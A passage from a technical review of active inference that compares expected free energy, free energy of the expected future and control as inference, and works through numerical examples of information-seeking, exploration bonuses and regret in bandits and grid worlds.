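G(a) = −E[ ln C(o) ] + error − information gain

where the error is the average divergence of the agent's posterior from the correct one. When the agent infers well, the error is close to zero, and G falls below the expected surprise by the amount of the information gain. An agent can then lower G just by widening this gap, without making its preferred observations any more likely.

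Millidge and colleagues also tried to derive expected free energy directly from the expected surprise. They got the right expression inside the average, but in the average, states and observations were unrelated. Fixing this would require assuming either that observations are independent of states or that the agent's belief is the same before and after it makes an observation. In both cases the agent learns nothing, so the information gain they wanted to explain is zero.

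None of this is an argument against using expected free energy in practice. Millidge and colleagues accept that exploring can leave an agent worse off now but better off later, which is also the usual defence of exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning. They suspect that the best exploration would come from planning over several connected steps and accounting for what the agent will learn. At the unlabelled doors, an agent that plans to sniff and then choose expects to find the bread with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, so it has a reason to sniff even without a bonus. The usual derivation of expected free energy removes this reason because it scores each step separately.

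### A divergence between two futures

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future. It is the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers:

FEEF(a) = E[ ln q(o, s | a) − ln C(o, s) ]

The new objective that Millidge and colleagues propose reduces to ordinary free energy for an observation that has already happened, provided that the agent's preferences don't distort how it reads the observation. An agent could therefore use this objective for both perception and planning. Expected free energy doesn't reduce in this way, so an agent that plans with it needs a separate objective for perception. Millidge and colleagues think one could argue that the free energy principle requires their objective, but they leave open which objective it requires, if any.

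If the preferred model keeps the agent's own posterior, so that C(o, s) = C(o) q(s | o), the posterior cancels and leaves

FEEF(a) = D( q(o | a) ‖ C(o) )

The agent then matches a distribution of outcomes, like the agent that pulled the lever and risked getting B. Expected free energy adds ambiguity, which is the average entropy of observations given the state.

### Looking at the gate

We can compute all three objectives by hand in an example with one hidden fact. Suppose a yard gate is equally likely to be open or shut. The agent can look through a window, which shows whether the gate is open, or at a blank wall. Looking doesn't move the gate. There are three possible observations (open gate, shut gate and wall), and the agent likes them equally, so each has a preference of 1/3. Looking through the window has an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.693, and looking at the wall has none.

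This doesn't yet determine the preferred model, because C(o, s) also has to connect observations with states. One option is to put the preferences in a prior over observations and keep the agent's ordinary posterior, C(o, s) = C(o) q(s | o). Under this preferred model, the window still shows the gate's true state. For both the window and the wall, the expected surprise and the free energy of the future are each ln 3, or 1.10. The expected free energy for the window is 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41.

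The other option is to put the preferences in the likelihood, C(o, s) = C(o | s) q(s | a), where C(o | s) is how often the agent would like to see o when the state is s. If the agent likes all three observations equally in both states, observations in the preferred world are independent of the gate. Expected free energy is then 1.10 for both actions, while the free energy of the future is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79 for the window.

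| Objective | Where the preferences are | Window | Wall | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Prior over observations | 0.41 | 1.10 | Window, by 0.69 |
| Free energy of the future | Prior over observations | 1.10 | 1.10 | Tie |
| Free energy of the expected future | Prior over observations | 0.41 | 1.10 | Window, by 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | Likelihood | 1.10 | 1.10 | Tie |
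| Free energy of the future | Likelihood | 1.79 | 1.10 | Wall, by 0.69 |
| Free energy of the expected future | Likelihood | 1.10 | 1.10 | Tie |

So the name of the objective doesn't tell us whether an agent will be curious. Millidge and colleagues write that an agent that minimises the free energy of the future explores as little as possible. In this example, that is true if the agent's preferences are in the likelihood. If they are in a prior over observations, and the agent infers correctly, it ignores information rather than avoiding it. Millidge and colleagues' term-by-term comparison puts the preferences in the likelihood for the free energy of the future and in the prior for expected free energy, so the first objective appears to penalise information and the second to reward it. When both use the same preferred model, they always differ by exactly one information gain.

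The example also shows a drawback of the free energy of the expected future. Suppose the window is replaced with a broken screen that shows an open or a shut gate at random, whatever the real gate is doing. With preferences in the prior over observations, expected free energy gives the screen 1.10, the same as the wall, because the agent can't learn anything from it. The free energy of the expected future gives the screen 0.41, the same as the working window. Millidge and colleagues mention that their objective draws agents towards unpredictable observations and count this as an additional form of exploration, but here it doesn't help the agent learn about the gate.

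### Active inference compared with control as inference

Active inference and control as inference also differ in where they place preferences. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) begins by comparing how each theory adds goals to a neutral model of the world. Control as inference encodes the reward in the likelihood of an added optimality variable and leaves the rest of the model neutral. Active inference adds no variable and instead biases the prior over observations.

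With the transition probabilities held fixed, control as inference weighs expected reward against an action term, the divergence from the prior over actions. When the agent can't see the state, its objective also penalises states whose observations are hard to predict. Active inference has the same action term if the agent infers a policy, but not if it infers a fixed sequence of actions. The active inference objective has no separate penalty for unpredictable observations, and it subtracts an information gain term that control as inference lacks. Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference produces only random exploration, while active inference directs exploration towards what the agent doesn't know.

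To show that the placement causes the difference, they construct a variant called likelihood-AIF, in which an active inference agent has a biased likelihood instead of a biased prior, and the information gain disappears. If the biased likelihood is also set equal to the probability of success, the objective is exactly that of control as inference. But the match is between likelihood-AIF with hidden states and control as inference with visible ones. The observations in likelihood-AIF already encode the reward, so they can't also provide evidence about the state, whereas control as inference has separate variables for reward and evidence.

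The two theories make different predictions when an agent chooses between looking through the window and looking at the wall. With equal rewards and no habitual preference for either, an agent using control as inference looks through the window half the time. An active inference agent with preferences over observations and a precision of 1 does so 67% of the time, because the expected information gain of 0.69 makes it exp(0.69), or about two, times as likely to choose the window as the wall. If an experimenter observes 67%, a control-as-inference model can fit the result by giving the view an extra reward of 0.69. To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenter can tell the agent beforehand whether the gate is open. The active inference agent then has nothing left to learn and drops to 50%, while the agent with the extra reward stays at 67%.

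Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, see much less difference between the two frameworks. They regard the optimality variable as only a general way to turn a cost into a log-likelihood, so they don't think it makes control as inference a different theory. In their version, the agent treats the observations it wants in the future as if it had already made them. Real measurements up to the present and desired ones after it go into a single sum of free energies. The agent estimates the state from the past terms and finds the controls from the future terms. Only the observation model changes at the present moment, from describing sensor noise to describing the cost of missing a target.

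They tested this on a linear system with Gaussian noise. The agent estimated the state under random controls for 50 steps, then switched to control and reproduced the standard linear-quadratic solution. Their objective is ordinary free energy with the desired observations as data, so it has no term that rewards gaining information. They therefore unified control as inference with a version of active inference that omits the disputed term.

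Their test also couldn't have revealed the difference. The controls don't appear in the formula for the Kalman filter's forecast variance, so in a system of this type every action yields the same information. Adding the information gain would lower every plan's score equally. A choice between the window and the wall would expose the difference, because the agent's action would then determine how much it learns.

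Imohiosen and colleagues mainly wanted better algorithms. In 2020 active inference had not matched the best methods for controlling complicated machines, and their translation lets researchers apply established solvers for nonlinear systems to it. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the two theories predict the same behaviour.

### Which versions of expected free energy agree

Expected free energy itself has several formulas in the literature, which researchers often treat as interchangeable. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, compare four of them:

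| Formulation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | D( q(o ∣ a) ‖ C(o) ) + H(o ∣ s) |
| Preferences and information gain | −E[ ln C(o) ] − I(s; o) |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | D( q(s ∣ a) ‖ C(s) ) + H(o ∣ s) |
| Expected energy minus entropy | −E[ ln C(o, s) ] − H(s) |

They assume that the preferred model has the same likelihood as the agent's ordinary model, so that a given state produces observations with the same probabilities in both. The two formulas with C(o) are then equal. The formulas with C(s) and C(o, s) are also equal to each other, but they can be larger than the ones with C(o). The difference is the average divergence of the agent's posterior from the posterior in the preferred model, and it is zero if each observation identifies one state.

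Champion and colleagues say that an agent that minimises the larger quantity will also minimise the smaller one, but they leave open whether the choice of quantity affects behaviour. A small example shows that it can. Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.7 to a fresh loaf, 0.1 to a mouldy loaf and 0.2 to an empty shelf. The mould is inside, so both loaves look the same, and the preferences over what the agent sees are 0.8 for a loaf and 0.2 for an empty shelf. The agent has to choose between a loaf it knows is mouldy and an empty shelf.

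| Choice | Score from preferences over observations | Score from preferences over states |
|---|---|---|
| Mouldy loaf | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Empty shelf | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Neither choice involves any ambiguity or leaves anything to learn, yet an agent that scores observations takes the mouldy loaf, while one that scores states takes the empty shelf.

The same choice can remove the agent's curiosity about the gate. If the state includes where the agent is looking as well as the gate's position, there are four states. If the agent likes all four equally, each view of the gate has a preference of 0.25 and the wall has 0.5. All four formulas then give 0.69 for both the window and the wall. The window still has an information gain of 0.69, but the lower preference for each view cancels it. A modeller who wants neutral preferences therefore has to decide whether the agent is neutral about what it sees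 or about which state it is in.

Modellers also can't match every set of preferences over observations with a set of preferences over states. In an example by Champion and colleagues, an observation occurs 60% of the time in one state and 40% in the other, like a detector that beeps at those rates when bread is present and absent. Even if bread were always present, the detector would beep only 60% of the time, so no preferences over states can match an agent's preference for hearing a beep 80% of the time. The equations give 2 for bread and −1 for no bread, which aren't probabilities. Programs that use only one kind of preference avoid this problem, but a modeller can't always convert a program that uses one kind into one that uses the other.

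The preferred model also cannot keep both the ordinary likelihood and the ordinary posterior. By Bayes' rule, p(s | o) / p(o | s) = p(s) / p(o). If both conditional distributions are the same in the two models, then C(s) must be proportional to p(s), and since both sum to 1, they are equal. The agent would then want exactly the states it already expected, and would have no goals of its own. Champion and colleagues found this combination of assumptions in a 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Karl Friston, and say that more recent accounts avoid it.

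The existing derivation doesn't support the formula with an explicit information gain. In a 2022 textbook, Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston assume that an agent will reach its preferred distribution of states, and from this they derive risk over states plus ambiguity. According to Champion and colleagues, nobody has derived the version with preferences over observations from first principles, so its only support is that it seems reasonable.

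In 2023, Friston and others tried a different derivation, starting from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems, observations reveal states and all four formulas agree. As Champion and colleagues point out, ambiguity is then close to zero by definition. Friston and others still keep the ambiguity term when they apply the theory, so that an agent seeks unambiguous situations. That is a sensible design for an agent in a noisy world, but a derivation that assumes almost no noise doesn't explain it.

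### Curiosity as a prior

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, offer the most direct reply to Millidge's challenge. They keep ordinary variational free energy as the objective and add what they call epistemic priors to the agent's model. Let θ stand for unknown constants in the model, such as the position of a gate that doesn't move. The three priors are

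p̃(a) ∝ exp( H[ q(s | a) ] )

p̃(s) ∝ exp( −E H[ q(o | s, θ) ] )

p̃(o, s) ∝ exp( D( q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s) ) )

The prior over actions favours actions that could lead to many different states. The prior over states favours those with predictable observations. The joint prior favours observations that teach the agent about θ. With these priors and a preference prior over states, Nuijten and colleagues prove that

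F[q] = E[ G(a) ] + complexity + constant

where the complexity is the divergence of the agent's predictions from its original model. The best distribution over plans is then

q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( −G(a) − complexity(a) )

They note that similar formulas for choosing plans already existed. Their contribution is to derive this one by minimising an ordinary free energy, the same process that governs perception.

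Suppose θ is the gate's position and the agent likes looking through the window and at the wall equally. Either view of the gate has a divergence of 0.69, so the joint prior gives it a weight of exp(0.69) = 2, while the wall has a weight of 1. The agent therefore looks through the window 67% of the time. In other words, it has a prior belief that it will see informative things, and it acts to make that belief come true.

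*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, the later paper by Nuijten and colleagues that compares corrections to planning, rewrites the result without the priors. At each step, one adds these entropies to the free energy of the model with preferences:

2 H(o | s, θ) − H(s | s_prev, a) − H(o | s)

Here s_prev is the previous state. One copy of H(o | s, θ) penalises ambiguity. The other copy combines with −H(o | s) to reward information about θ, and the remaining term rewards a spread of future states. The identity is exact because each prior is an exponential, and free energy contains minus the logarithm of the prior, which undoes the exponential. The identity alone doesn't turn inference into planning, so Nuijten and colleagues also add Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' planning correction, which penalises action entropy. With this correction, the agent looks through the window every time.

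These results are compatible with Millidge's. Millidge and colleagues found that, for an agent with a given preferred model, free energy implies no reward for information beyond what expected free energy adds. Nuijten and colleagues looked for a model that would make ordinary free energy produce this reward, and found one. Minimising free energy can therefore lead to curiosity if the agent's model already contains a prior in favour of learning.

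But the same method would work for almost any other term. If we put a minus sign in front of the divergence in the joint prior, the weight of each view of the gate falls from 2 to 0.5 and the agent looks through the window only 33% of the time. The proof that it is minimising variational free energy still holds. The positive sign therefore comes from the epistemic priors, and free energy minimisation doesn't explain it. An exploration bonus plays much the same role when control as inference includes it in the probability of success.

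An epistemic prior also isn't a prior in the usual sense, because it depends on the posterior that the agent is trying to compute. An ordinary prior is what the agent believed before it started, and an experimenter can measure it separately, as with the raisin tickets. The weight of 2 for a view of the gate would drop to 1 if the agent already knew the gate's position, without any change in what it wants. An earlier version, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), treats the factor that normalises these priors as a constant that doesn't affect the minimum. This is true while the agent's predictions stay fixed, but in general the factor depends on them too.

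Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge the circular dependence. They also write that what is specific to active inference "lives entirely" in the choice of entropy correction, which implies that the modeller chooses the term. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) shows how this choice works for an agent that also has to learn how its actions change the world. A fourth epistemic prior rewards information about the transition probabilities. The paper describes the method as keeping the objective and changing the model, with one epistemic prior for each term that the model lacks.

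Once the modeller has chosen the priors, they can't adjust the strength or sign of the information-seeking term. The formulas determine the value of each observation for any given set of beliefs, so they give definite predictions about the agent, such as the drop to 50% when it learns about the gate in advance. Those predictions test the chosen formulas. If they succeeded, that would support expected free energy over rivals with no information term, but it wouldn't show that the free energy principle requires the term.

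The rewriting also gives active inference a new algorithm. Nuijten and colleagues handle the circular dependence by introducing an extra conditional distribution for each entropy and adjusting it along with the agent's beliefs. The agent can then plan with modified belief propagation. Because the entropies have opposite signs, the algorithm has to minimise over some of the extra distributions and maximise over others. The usual convergence guarantees no longer apply, and the experimenters slowed the updates to keep them stable.

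Two agents with the same epistemic priors can behave differently. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, distinguish having a reason to seek information from being able to plan around it. In the room with the lamp and two buttons, the priors can give an agent a reason to see the lamp. But if its q treats future actions as independent of future states, it can't represent the plan of pressing whichever button matches the colour. If q allows that dependence, the agent can represent the same kind of plan as sophisticated inference does, without searching a tree of possible futures. Nuijten and de Vries describe this as a correspondence between representations and don't claim that the two methods always choose the same actions.

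## What the information-seeking term changes in behaviour

Expected free energy contains a reward for information gain, but this makes no difference in linear Gaussian systems like the one that Imohiosen and colleagues used, where every action yields the same information. Suppose an agent pushes a cart along a track, with each push adding to its position, and reads the position from a noisy sensor. The information gain from the next reading is

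I = ½ ln( 1 + P / R )

where P is the variance of the predicted position and R is the variance of the sensor noise. The position itself doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent learns as much after a small push as after a large one.

In *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) compared pushes of 1 and 10 units. With their settings, the information gain is 0.69 nats per dimension for both. It rises to 0.90 if the push is less predictable, because the agent then has more to find out. However, the agent can calculate this increase before it sees any data, and the increase is the same everywhere on the track. Engineers widely use linear Gaussian state space models.

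The result changes if actions multiply the state instead of adding to it. Tripling the cart's position also triples any error in the agent's estimate, so the agent learns more from the next reading. An agent that sought only information would pick the largest multiplier. But expected free energy also equals the divergence between predicted and preferred observations plus ambiguity. Here the ambiguity is the entropy of the sensor noise, which no action affects. Koudahl and colleagues conclude that only the divergence guides the agent, and that it therefore doesn't explore.

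That conclusion depends on what we compare the agent with, because minimising a divergence already rewards varied observations. Suppose an agent estimates its position as 1 with a variance of 1, both noise variances are 1, and it prefers readings around 3 with a variance of 3. It can multiply its position by 1 or by 2. The expected surprise is 2.63 either way, so an agent without the information term, which minimises only expected surprise, is indifferent. An agent with the term multiplies by 2, because the information gain is 0.90 rather than 0.55. Agents with and without the term are guaranteed to act alike only when controls are additive and equally predictable.

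### What a reward-maximiser would pay for information

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, by Ran Wei, uses the Bayes-optimal policy as the standard for judging whether the information-seeking term helps. This policy has no such term, but it takes account of what it will learn when it plans, so it seeks information that will help it earn more reward.

Wei compares it with two other agents. An open-loop agent plans as if it will learn nothing from future observations, although it updates its beliefs when they arrive. The standard active inference agent plans the same way but adds information gain to its reward. All three agents know how the world works and are uncertain only about its current state.

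At the unlabelled doors, a sniff raises the chance of finding the bread from 0.5 to 0.8 and provides 0.19 nats of information. The table shows the most reward each agent would give up for a sniff, and for a look at the yard gate, which has nothing to do with bread. The log preferences equal the rewards, so one nat counts as one unit of reward.

| Agent | Sniff, bread worth 1 | Sniff, bread worth 10 | Look at the gate |
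|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Open-loop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop with information gain | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The information term gives the third agent a reason to sniff that the second one lacks. But the amount it will give up for information doesn't depend on what the bread is worth, and it will give up the most to look at the gate, which is no use to it. A designer can change these amounts by making the preferences sharper or flatter, since multiplying the log preferences by β is equivalent to dividing the information gain by β. With β = 0.64, the agent will give up the correct 0.30 for a sniff when the bread is worth 1, but it will also give up 1.08 to look at the gate.

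Wei's main theorem bounds how much reward the two open-loop agents lose compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. For the agent without the information term,

loss ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R I / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the size of the largest reward, and I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. ε measures how badly the agent misjudges that policy's actions, and C limits how much more often the agent gets into any situation than that policy would. For the active inference agent, the bound is lower by

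(C + 1) I / (1 − γ)

With rewards no larger than 1, this removes a ninth of the second term when γ = 0.9 and about a hundredth when γ = 0.99.

The theorem compares upper bounds on the agents' losses, which doesn't prove that the agent with the lower bound loses less. Wei also assumes that the active inference agent misjudges the optimal policy's actions no more than the open-loop agent does, which is part of what one would want to prove. The theorem further assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, nearly three times as much as learning how a fair coin landed. Under this assumption, with γ = 0.9, R = 1 and the smallest possible C, the bound for the active inference agent is at least 320, although no policy can lose more than 20. Wei describes the assumptions and the bounds as conservative, and notes that in many tasks the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after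 which the three agents behave much the same.

The advice on specifying objectives doesn't depend on the bound. In an ordinary partially observable task, an agent does at least as well on average if its beliefs become more certain. The information-gain term works against this, because an uncertain agent has more information left to gain. Wei concludes that a designer has to set the preferences so that total reward outweighs total information, or the agent may neglect its task.

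Under sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme, the agent plans for what it will learn, so it already counts the 0.30 that a sniff is worth. At the doors, the information term adds nothing to this, because opening either door reveals where the pantry is, and the total information is 0.69 nats with or without a sniff. The agent therefore values the sniff correctly, but it still values the look at the gate at 0.69.

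### Three grid worlds

In their work on planning corrections, Nuijten and colleagues removed the information terms from an active inference agent and measured the effect in three grid worlds with unknown layouts. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes and can use a step to switch its sensors to a more accurate mode that stays on. In RockSample, it can check rocks from a distance, collect them for a reward or a penalty depending on their quality, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its clues sharper for one step only.

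They ran each method for 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With the planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Also rewarding varied future states | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method that penalises ambiguity but ignores information about the layout | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
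| All the terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The fourth method does well on the lake because the better sensor mode lasts, so the agent can reach a situation where its observations are less ambiguous. Checking a rock has no such lasting effect and gives one reading, which is useful only for what it reveals about the rock. The agent with all the terms checked rocks and collected 98.7% of the good ones, while the others walked straight to the exit.

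These are large effects, but every agent in the comparison, like Wei's open-loop agents, holds its beliefs about the layout fixed while it plans. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be worth 1 or −2. Collecting it blindly loses 0.5 on average. An agent that could check it perfectly, and planned to collect it only if it was good, would expect to gain 0.5, so it would check the rock even without an information term. RockSample has long been a benchmark for planners that maximise reward in this way, but Nuijten and colleagues didn't include one. Their experiments show that the term makes up for a planner's failure to anticipate learning, but not that it improves on a planner that anticipates it.

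### A bonus that fades too fast

The Bayes-optimal policy usually takes too much computation to find when the agent also has to learn how its actions change the world. The usual substitute is an exploration bonus large enough to cover the likely error in the agent's estimate of an action's value, so that the agent never undervalues a good action for long.

Kandemir and Çelikok asked whether information gain can serve as this bonus. They gave several agents the same beliefs about the transition probabilities and the same way of planning, so the greedy versions differed only in the bonus. They prove that the information gain from trying an action once more shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried it. The error in the estimated value shrinks only like 1/√N.

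| Number of tries | Information gain, about 1/N | Estimation error, about 1/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The reason is that information gain behaves like a variance, while the error behaves like a standard deviation.

Suppose a left lever always pays 0.5, and a right lever pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The right lever is better on average, but about one time in six it pays four times or fewer in its first ten pulls. If it has paid four times, the agent estimates its value at 0.4. Another pull would yield about 0.05 nats of information, so with a weight of 1 on information, the right lever scores 0.45 and the agent pulls the left one. Pulling the left lever gives no information about the right one, so the right lever's score never changes and the agent keeps pulling left, losing an average of 0.1 per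 pull. A bonus of 1/√10, or about 0.32, in place of the information term would have raised the right lever's score to 0.72, and the agent would have kept trying it.

A larger weight only postpones this. With a weight of 100, the bonus falls to the size of the error after about 10,000 tries, and the agent can still abandon an action that is better by about 0.01. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that for any fixed weight there is a task with four states, two actions and two steps in which the agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of playing the best action only a limited number of times. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Avoiding this would require a weight that grows at least as fast as √K, so the designer would have to give flatter preferences to an agent that runs for more episodes. At a fixed precision, the usual softmax version of active inference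 also has linear regret, for the same reason that control as inference does.

The part of expected free energy that rewards information about states causes a different problem. If the agent can see the state, this information equals the entropy of the state it will end up in, which doesn't shrink with experience. Suppose one door leads to bread worth 1 and another opens at random onto one of ten empty rooms. The second door gives ln 10 (2.30) nats of information every time, so with β = 1 the agent never chooses the bread. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this term can cause linear regret even in an agent that knows all the transition probabilities and rewards.

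Their repair is to drop the information about states and take the square root of the information about transitions:

bonus = 2 · range(V) · √( ℓ · information gain ) + a smaller term

where range(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the possible next states, and ℓ is a factor that grows slowly with the amount of confidence required. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions differ by D nats, the average of any quantity with a range of 1 differs between them by at most √(D/2). A difference of 0.0001 nats can therefore hide an error of up to 0.007. Smaller exponents would be too generous. For example, a fourth root would make the agent explore for so long that its regret could grow like the three-quarter power of K.

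With the square root, regret grows only like √K. The proven bound is still worse than that of Bayes-UCBVI, a method whose bonus covers only the uncertainty about the expected value of the next state. The agent with the square root explores enough to learn the whole distribution over next states, so if an action can lead to 100 different states, its bound is ten times as large. Therefore, when the reward stays the same, information gain increases regret without the square root and brings no advantage even with it.

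### Bandits that stand still and bandits that change

The lever problem is a small multi-armed bandit, the standard test of when to explore. Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, had already seen agents get stuck in this way. In their tasks, one arm pays out with a probability slightly above 0.5 and between 9 and 79 others with a probability of exactly 0.5. They simplified expected free energy until the agent picks the arm with the highest value of

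μ + 1 / (4λN)

where μ is the estimated probability of a payout, N is the number of observations, and λ is the precision of the preference for payouts. They set λ to 0.1 because this worked well across many versions of the task. The bonus is then 2.5/N. It equals the standard error of the estimate, about 0.5/√N, after 25 pulls. After 400 pulls it is 0.006, and the standard error is 0.025.

They compared this agent with a Bayesian upper confidence bound method, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and a version of Thompson sampling. Active inference did better at first, and with ten arms it stayed ahead for about 10,000 trials. After that, its regret grew faster than that of the other two, because some of the 1,000 simulated agents had settled on a wrong arm and were overconfident about it. The problem was worse with fewer arms, because the agents tried each arm more often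 and so settled on one sooner.

The best value of λ fell as the runs got longer, as Kandemir and Çelikok's theorem would lead us to expect. Marković and colleagues tried reducing λ with the logarithm of time, and also letting the agent learn it, but neither worked. The first attempt may have failed because a logarithm grows much more slowly than the square root the theorem requires.

Active inference did much better when the best arm changed from time to time. With a fixed gap between the best arm and the rest, it had lower regret than both other methods in every condition, although its lead shrank as changes became more frequent and arms more numerous. An agent that expects changes partly forgets what it has learned, so its bonus never disappears. It also gains from settling quickly on an arm, because that arm will soon stop being the best. When the experimenters redrew every arm's payout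 probability at each change, the upper confidence bound method beat the simplified agent in the easiest condition, with ten arms and rare changes, but only tied with an agent that used the exact expected free energy.

The lead in changing tasks comes partly from tuning. Marković and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for these tasks after checking how it affected regret, while the other methods had no corresponding setting to adjust. They also left out bandit algorithms designed for changing tasks.

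### Goals chosen after the data

Kandemir and Çelikok found one setting where the repaired agent has an advantage over Bayes-UCBVI. The goal has to change between episodes, and whoever sets it has to use the agent's own data.

For example, suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If somebody had picked 50 rooms in advance and put a reward of 1 in each, the agent would estimate the action's value as 0.5, with a typical error of 0.005. If instead an adversary looks at the agent's records and puts the rewards in the rooms that came up fewer than 100 times, there will again be about 50 of them. The action is still worth about 0.5, but the agent will estimate it at about 0.46. This error is eight times as large because the adversary's goal includes only undercounted rooms, so their sampling errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

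Bayes-UCBVI's bonus covers the error for any goal fixed in advance, but not for this one. Under such goals, Bayes-UCBVI can stop playing the best action, with regret of order at least K / ln K. The repaired agent's bonus doesn't depend on the goal. With a uniform prior over next states, that bonus covers the error for every goal at once, and the agent's regret still grows only as √K, up to logarithmic factors.

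This protection raises the agent's worst-case regret to √S times what it would be under a fixed goal, where S is the number of states. No agent that ignores past goals can avoid this increase. An agent that treats past goals as evidence can reduce the factor to the fourth root of S, because an adversary who knows the transition probabilities reveals some of that knowledge through the goals it sets. With 10,000 states, the factor is 10 instead of 100. Active inference can't achieve this reduction because its model conditions on goals without learning from them.

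Kandemir and Çelikok suggest that the setting is relevant to agents that choose their own goals, such as an animal whose target body weight shifts with its history. The rule that sets the goals doesn't have to be hostile or know anything the agent doesn't. Even so, the bonus that helps here is one that covers the whole distribution of next states, and older methods get such a bonus from visit counts, without computing any information gain.

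### When the term makes an agent less curious

All of these results assume that the agent computes its information gain correctly, which may not be true in large systems that learn from images. Champion, Grześ and colleagues, in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, built a neural-network agent that had to drag a shape in an image across the bottom edge, near the correct corner. A version that pursued only reward solved the task, with an average score of 0.99. A version that minimised expected free energy scored −0.02 and moved the shape straight down almost every time.

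The experimenters then trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps before adding a fraction of the information term. Adding 1% cut the reward sharply. The two versions behaved alike only when the experimenters weighted reward so heavily that the term had little effect. With a reward weight of 5,000 and a larger network for estimating values, the two versions scored 0.97 and 0.96.

Champion and colleagues traced the failure to the formula. Expected free energy contains

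E[ ln q(s | a) − ln p(s | o) ]

where q(s | a) is the agent's prediction of the next state and p(s | o) is its belief after seeing the observation. If the average runs over states and observations that occur together, this is minus the information gain, so minimising it makes an agent curious. The neural version instead compares the prediction with the belief formed from the next image, and takes the average over states drawn from the prediction alone. The states in the average then no longer match the image, and the term becomes an ordinary KL divergence. An agent that minimises it avoids images that would change its mind.

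The yard gate example shows the reversal. Suppose the agent gives even odds that the gate is open, and looking through the window would make it 99% sure either way. The true information gain is 0.64 nats, which should lower the window's score. Instead, the neural formula adds 1.61 to the window's score and nothing to the score of a blank wall, so the agent looks at the wall because its score is lower.

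In the image task, an agent can keep this penalty small by repeating one action until it predicts the results well. Moving down is the best action to repeat because it earns zero on average, whereas any other action repeated for 50 steps earns −1. Champion and colleagues say this version of the formula has become typical in deep active inference, and consider it an open question which version is correct. Their experiment is therefore evidence against a commonly used formula, but provides little evidence about agents that actually seek information.

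### Fitting the term to human choices

Researchers also fit active inference models to people's choices. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (2025) uses a model in which a person minimises free energy to infer the hidden state of the task, their own plan, the probabilities that govern the task, and their precision. If a model like this fits people's choices better than a reinforcement learning model with no bonus, that is evidence that people value uncertain options, but not that they value information gain in particular, because many other bonuses would also make uncertain options attractive.

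In an ordinary bandit task, it is hard to tell from choices alone whether somebody is following information gain or the simplest of these bonuses. Marković and colleagues' approximation of information gain is a bonus proportional to 1/N, so somebody who simply prefers options they have seldom tried would make nearly the same choices if that preference were suitably weighted.

It should be easier to tell 1/N from 1/√N. An experimenter could ask people to choose between two options with equal estimated payoffs, using one pair they have tried 4 and 16 times and another they have tried 16 and 64 times. If people follow information gain, the log odds of picking the less familiar option should be about four times as large for the first pair as for the second. With a bonus of 1/√N, the log odds should be twice as large. The weight of the bonus and the randomness of the choices cancel out of both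 ratios.

A second test varies the payout rate. After 16 tries, the standard error is 0.125 for an option that pays half the time and 0.054 for one that pays 95% of the time. The expected information gain from one more try is about 0.03 nats for both. Once the experimenter has allowed for the difference in payoffs, a person guided by standard error should therefore explore the first option more, while one guided by information gain should explore both equally.

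An experimenter could separate information gain from a preference for unfamiliar options by using two levers that have the same payoffs and that people have pulled equally often. One always lights a white lamp, and the other lights one of ten colours at random, with unknown probabilities and no connection to the payoff. After 100 pulls of each, another pull of the second lever yields roughly 0.045 nats more information than another pull of the first. Only someone who values information for its own sake has a reason to prefer the second lever, but the difference is small, so the experimenter would need to record many choices or test people after fewer pulls.

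## Entropy bonuses and information terms read as curiosity, empowerment or robustness

Researchers have described the entropy bonus as a kind of curiosity, as a kind of empowerment and as protection against a wrong reward. Each description fits under certain conditions, and they predict different behaviour when those conditions fail. For example, an agent that seeks information gain has no incentive to keep pulling a lever for information once it knows what the lever does, but a fixed entropy bonus still rewards the agent by −ln π(a | s) for each action, whether or not it learns anything.

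### Actions that make a difference

Empowerment depends on the mutual information between an action and the state that follows it, which we can split into two parts:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

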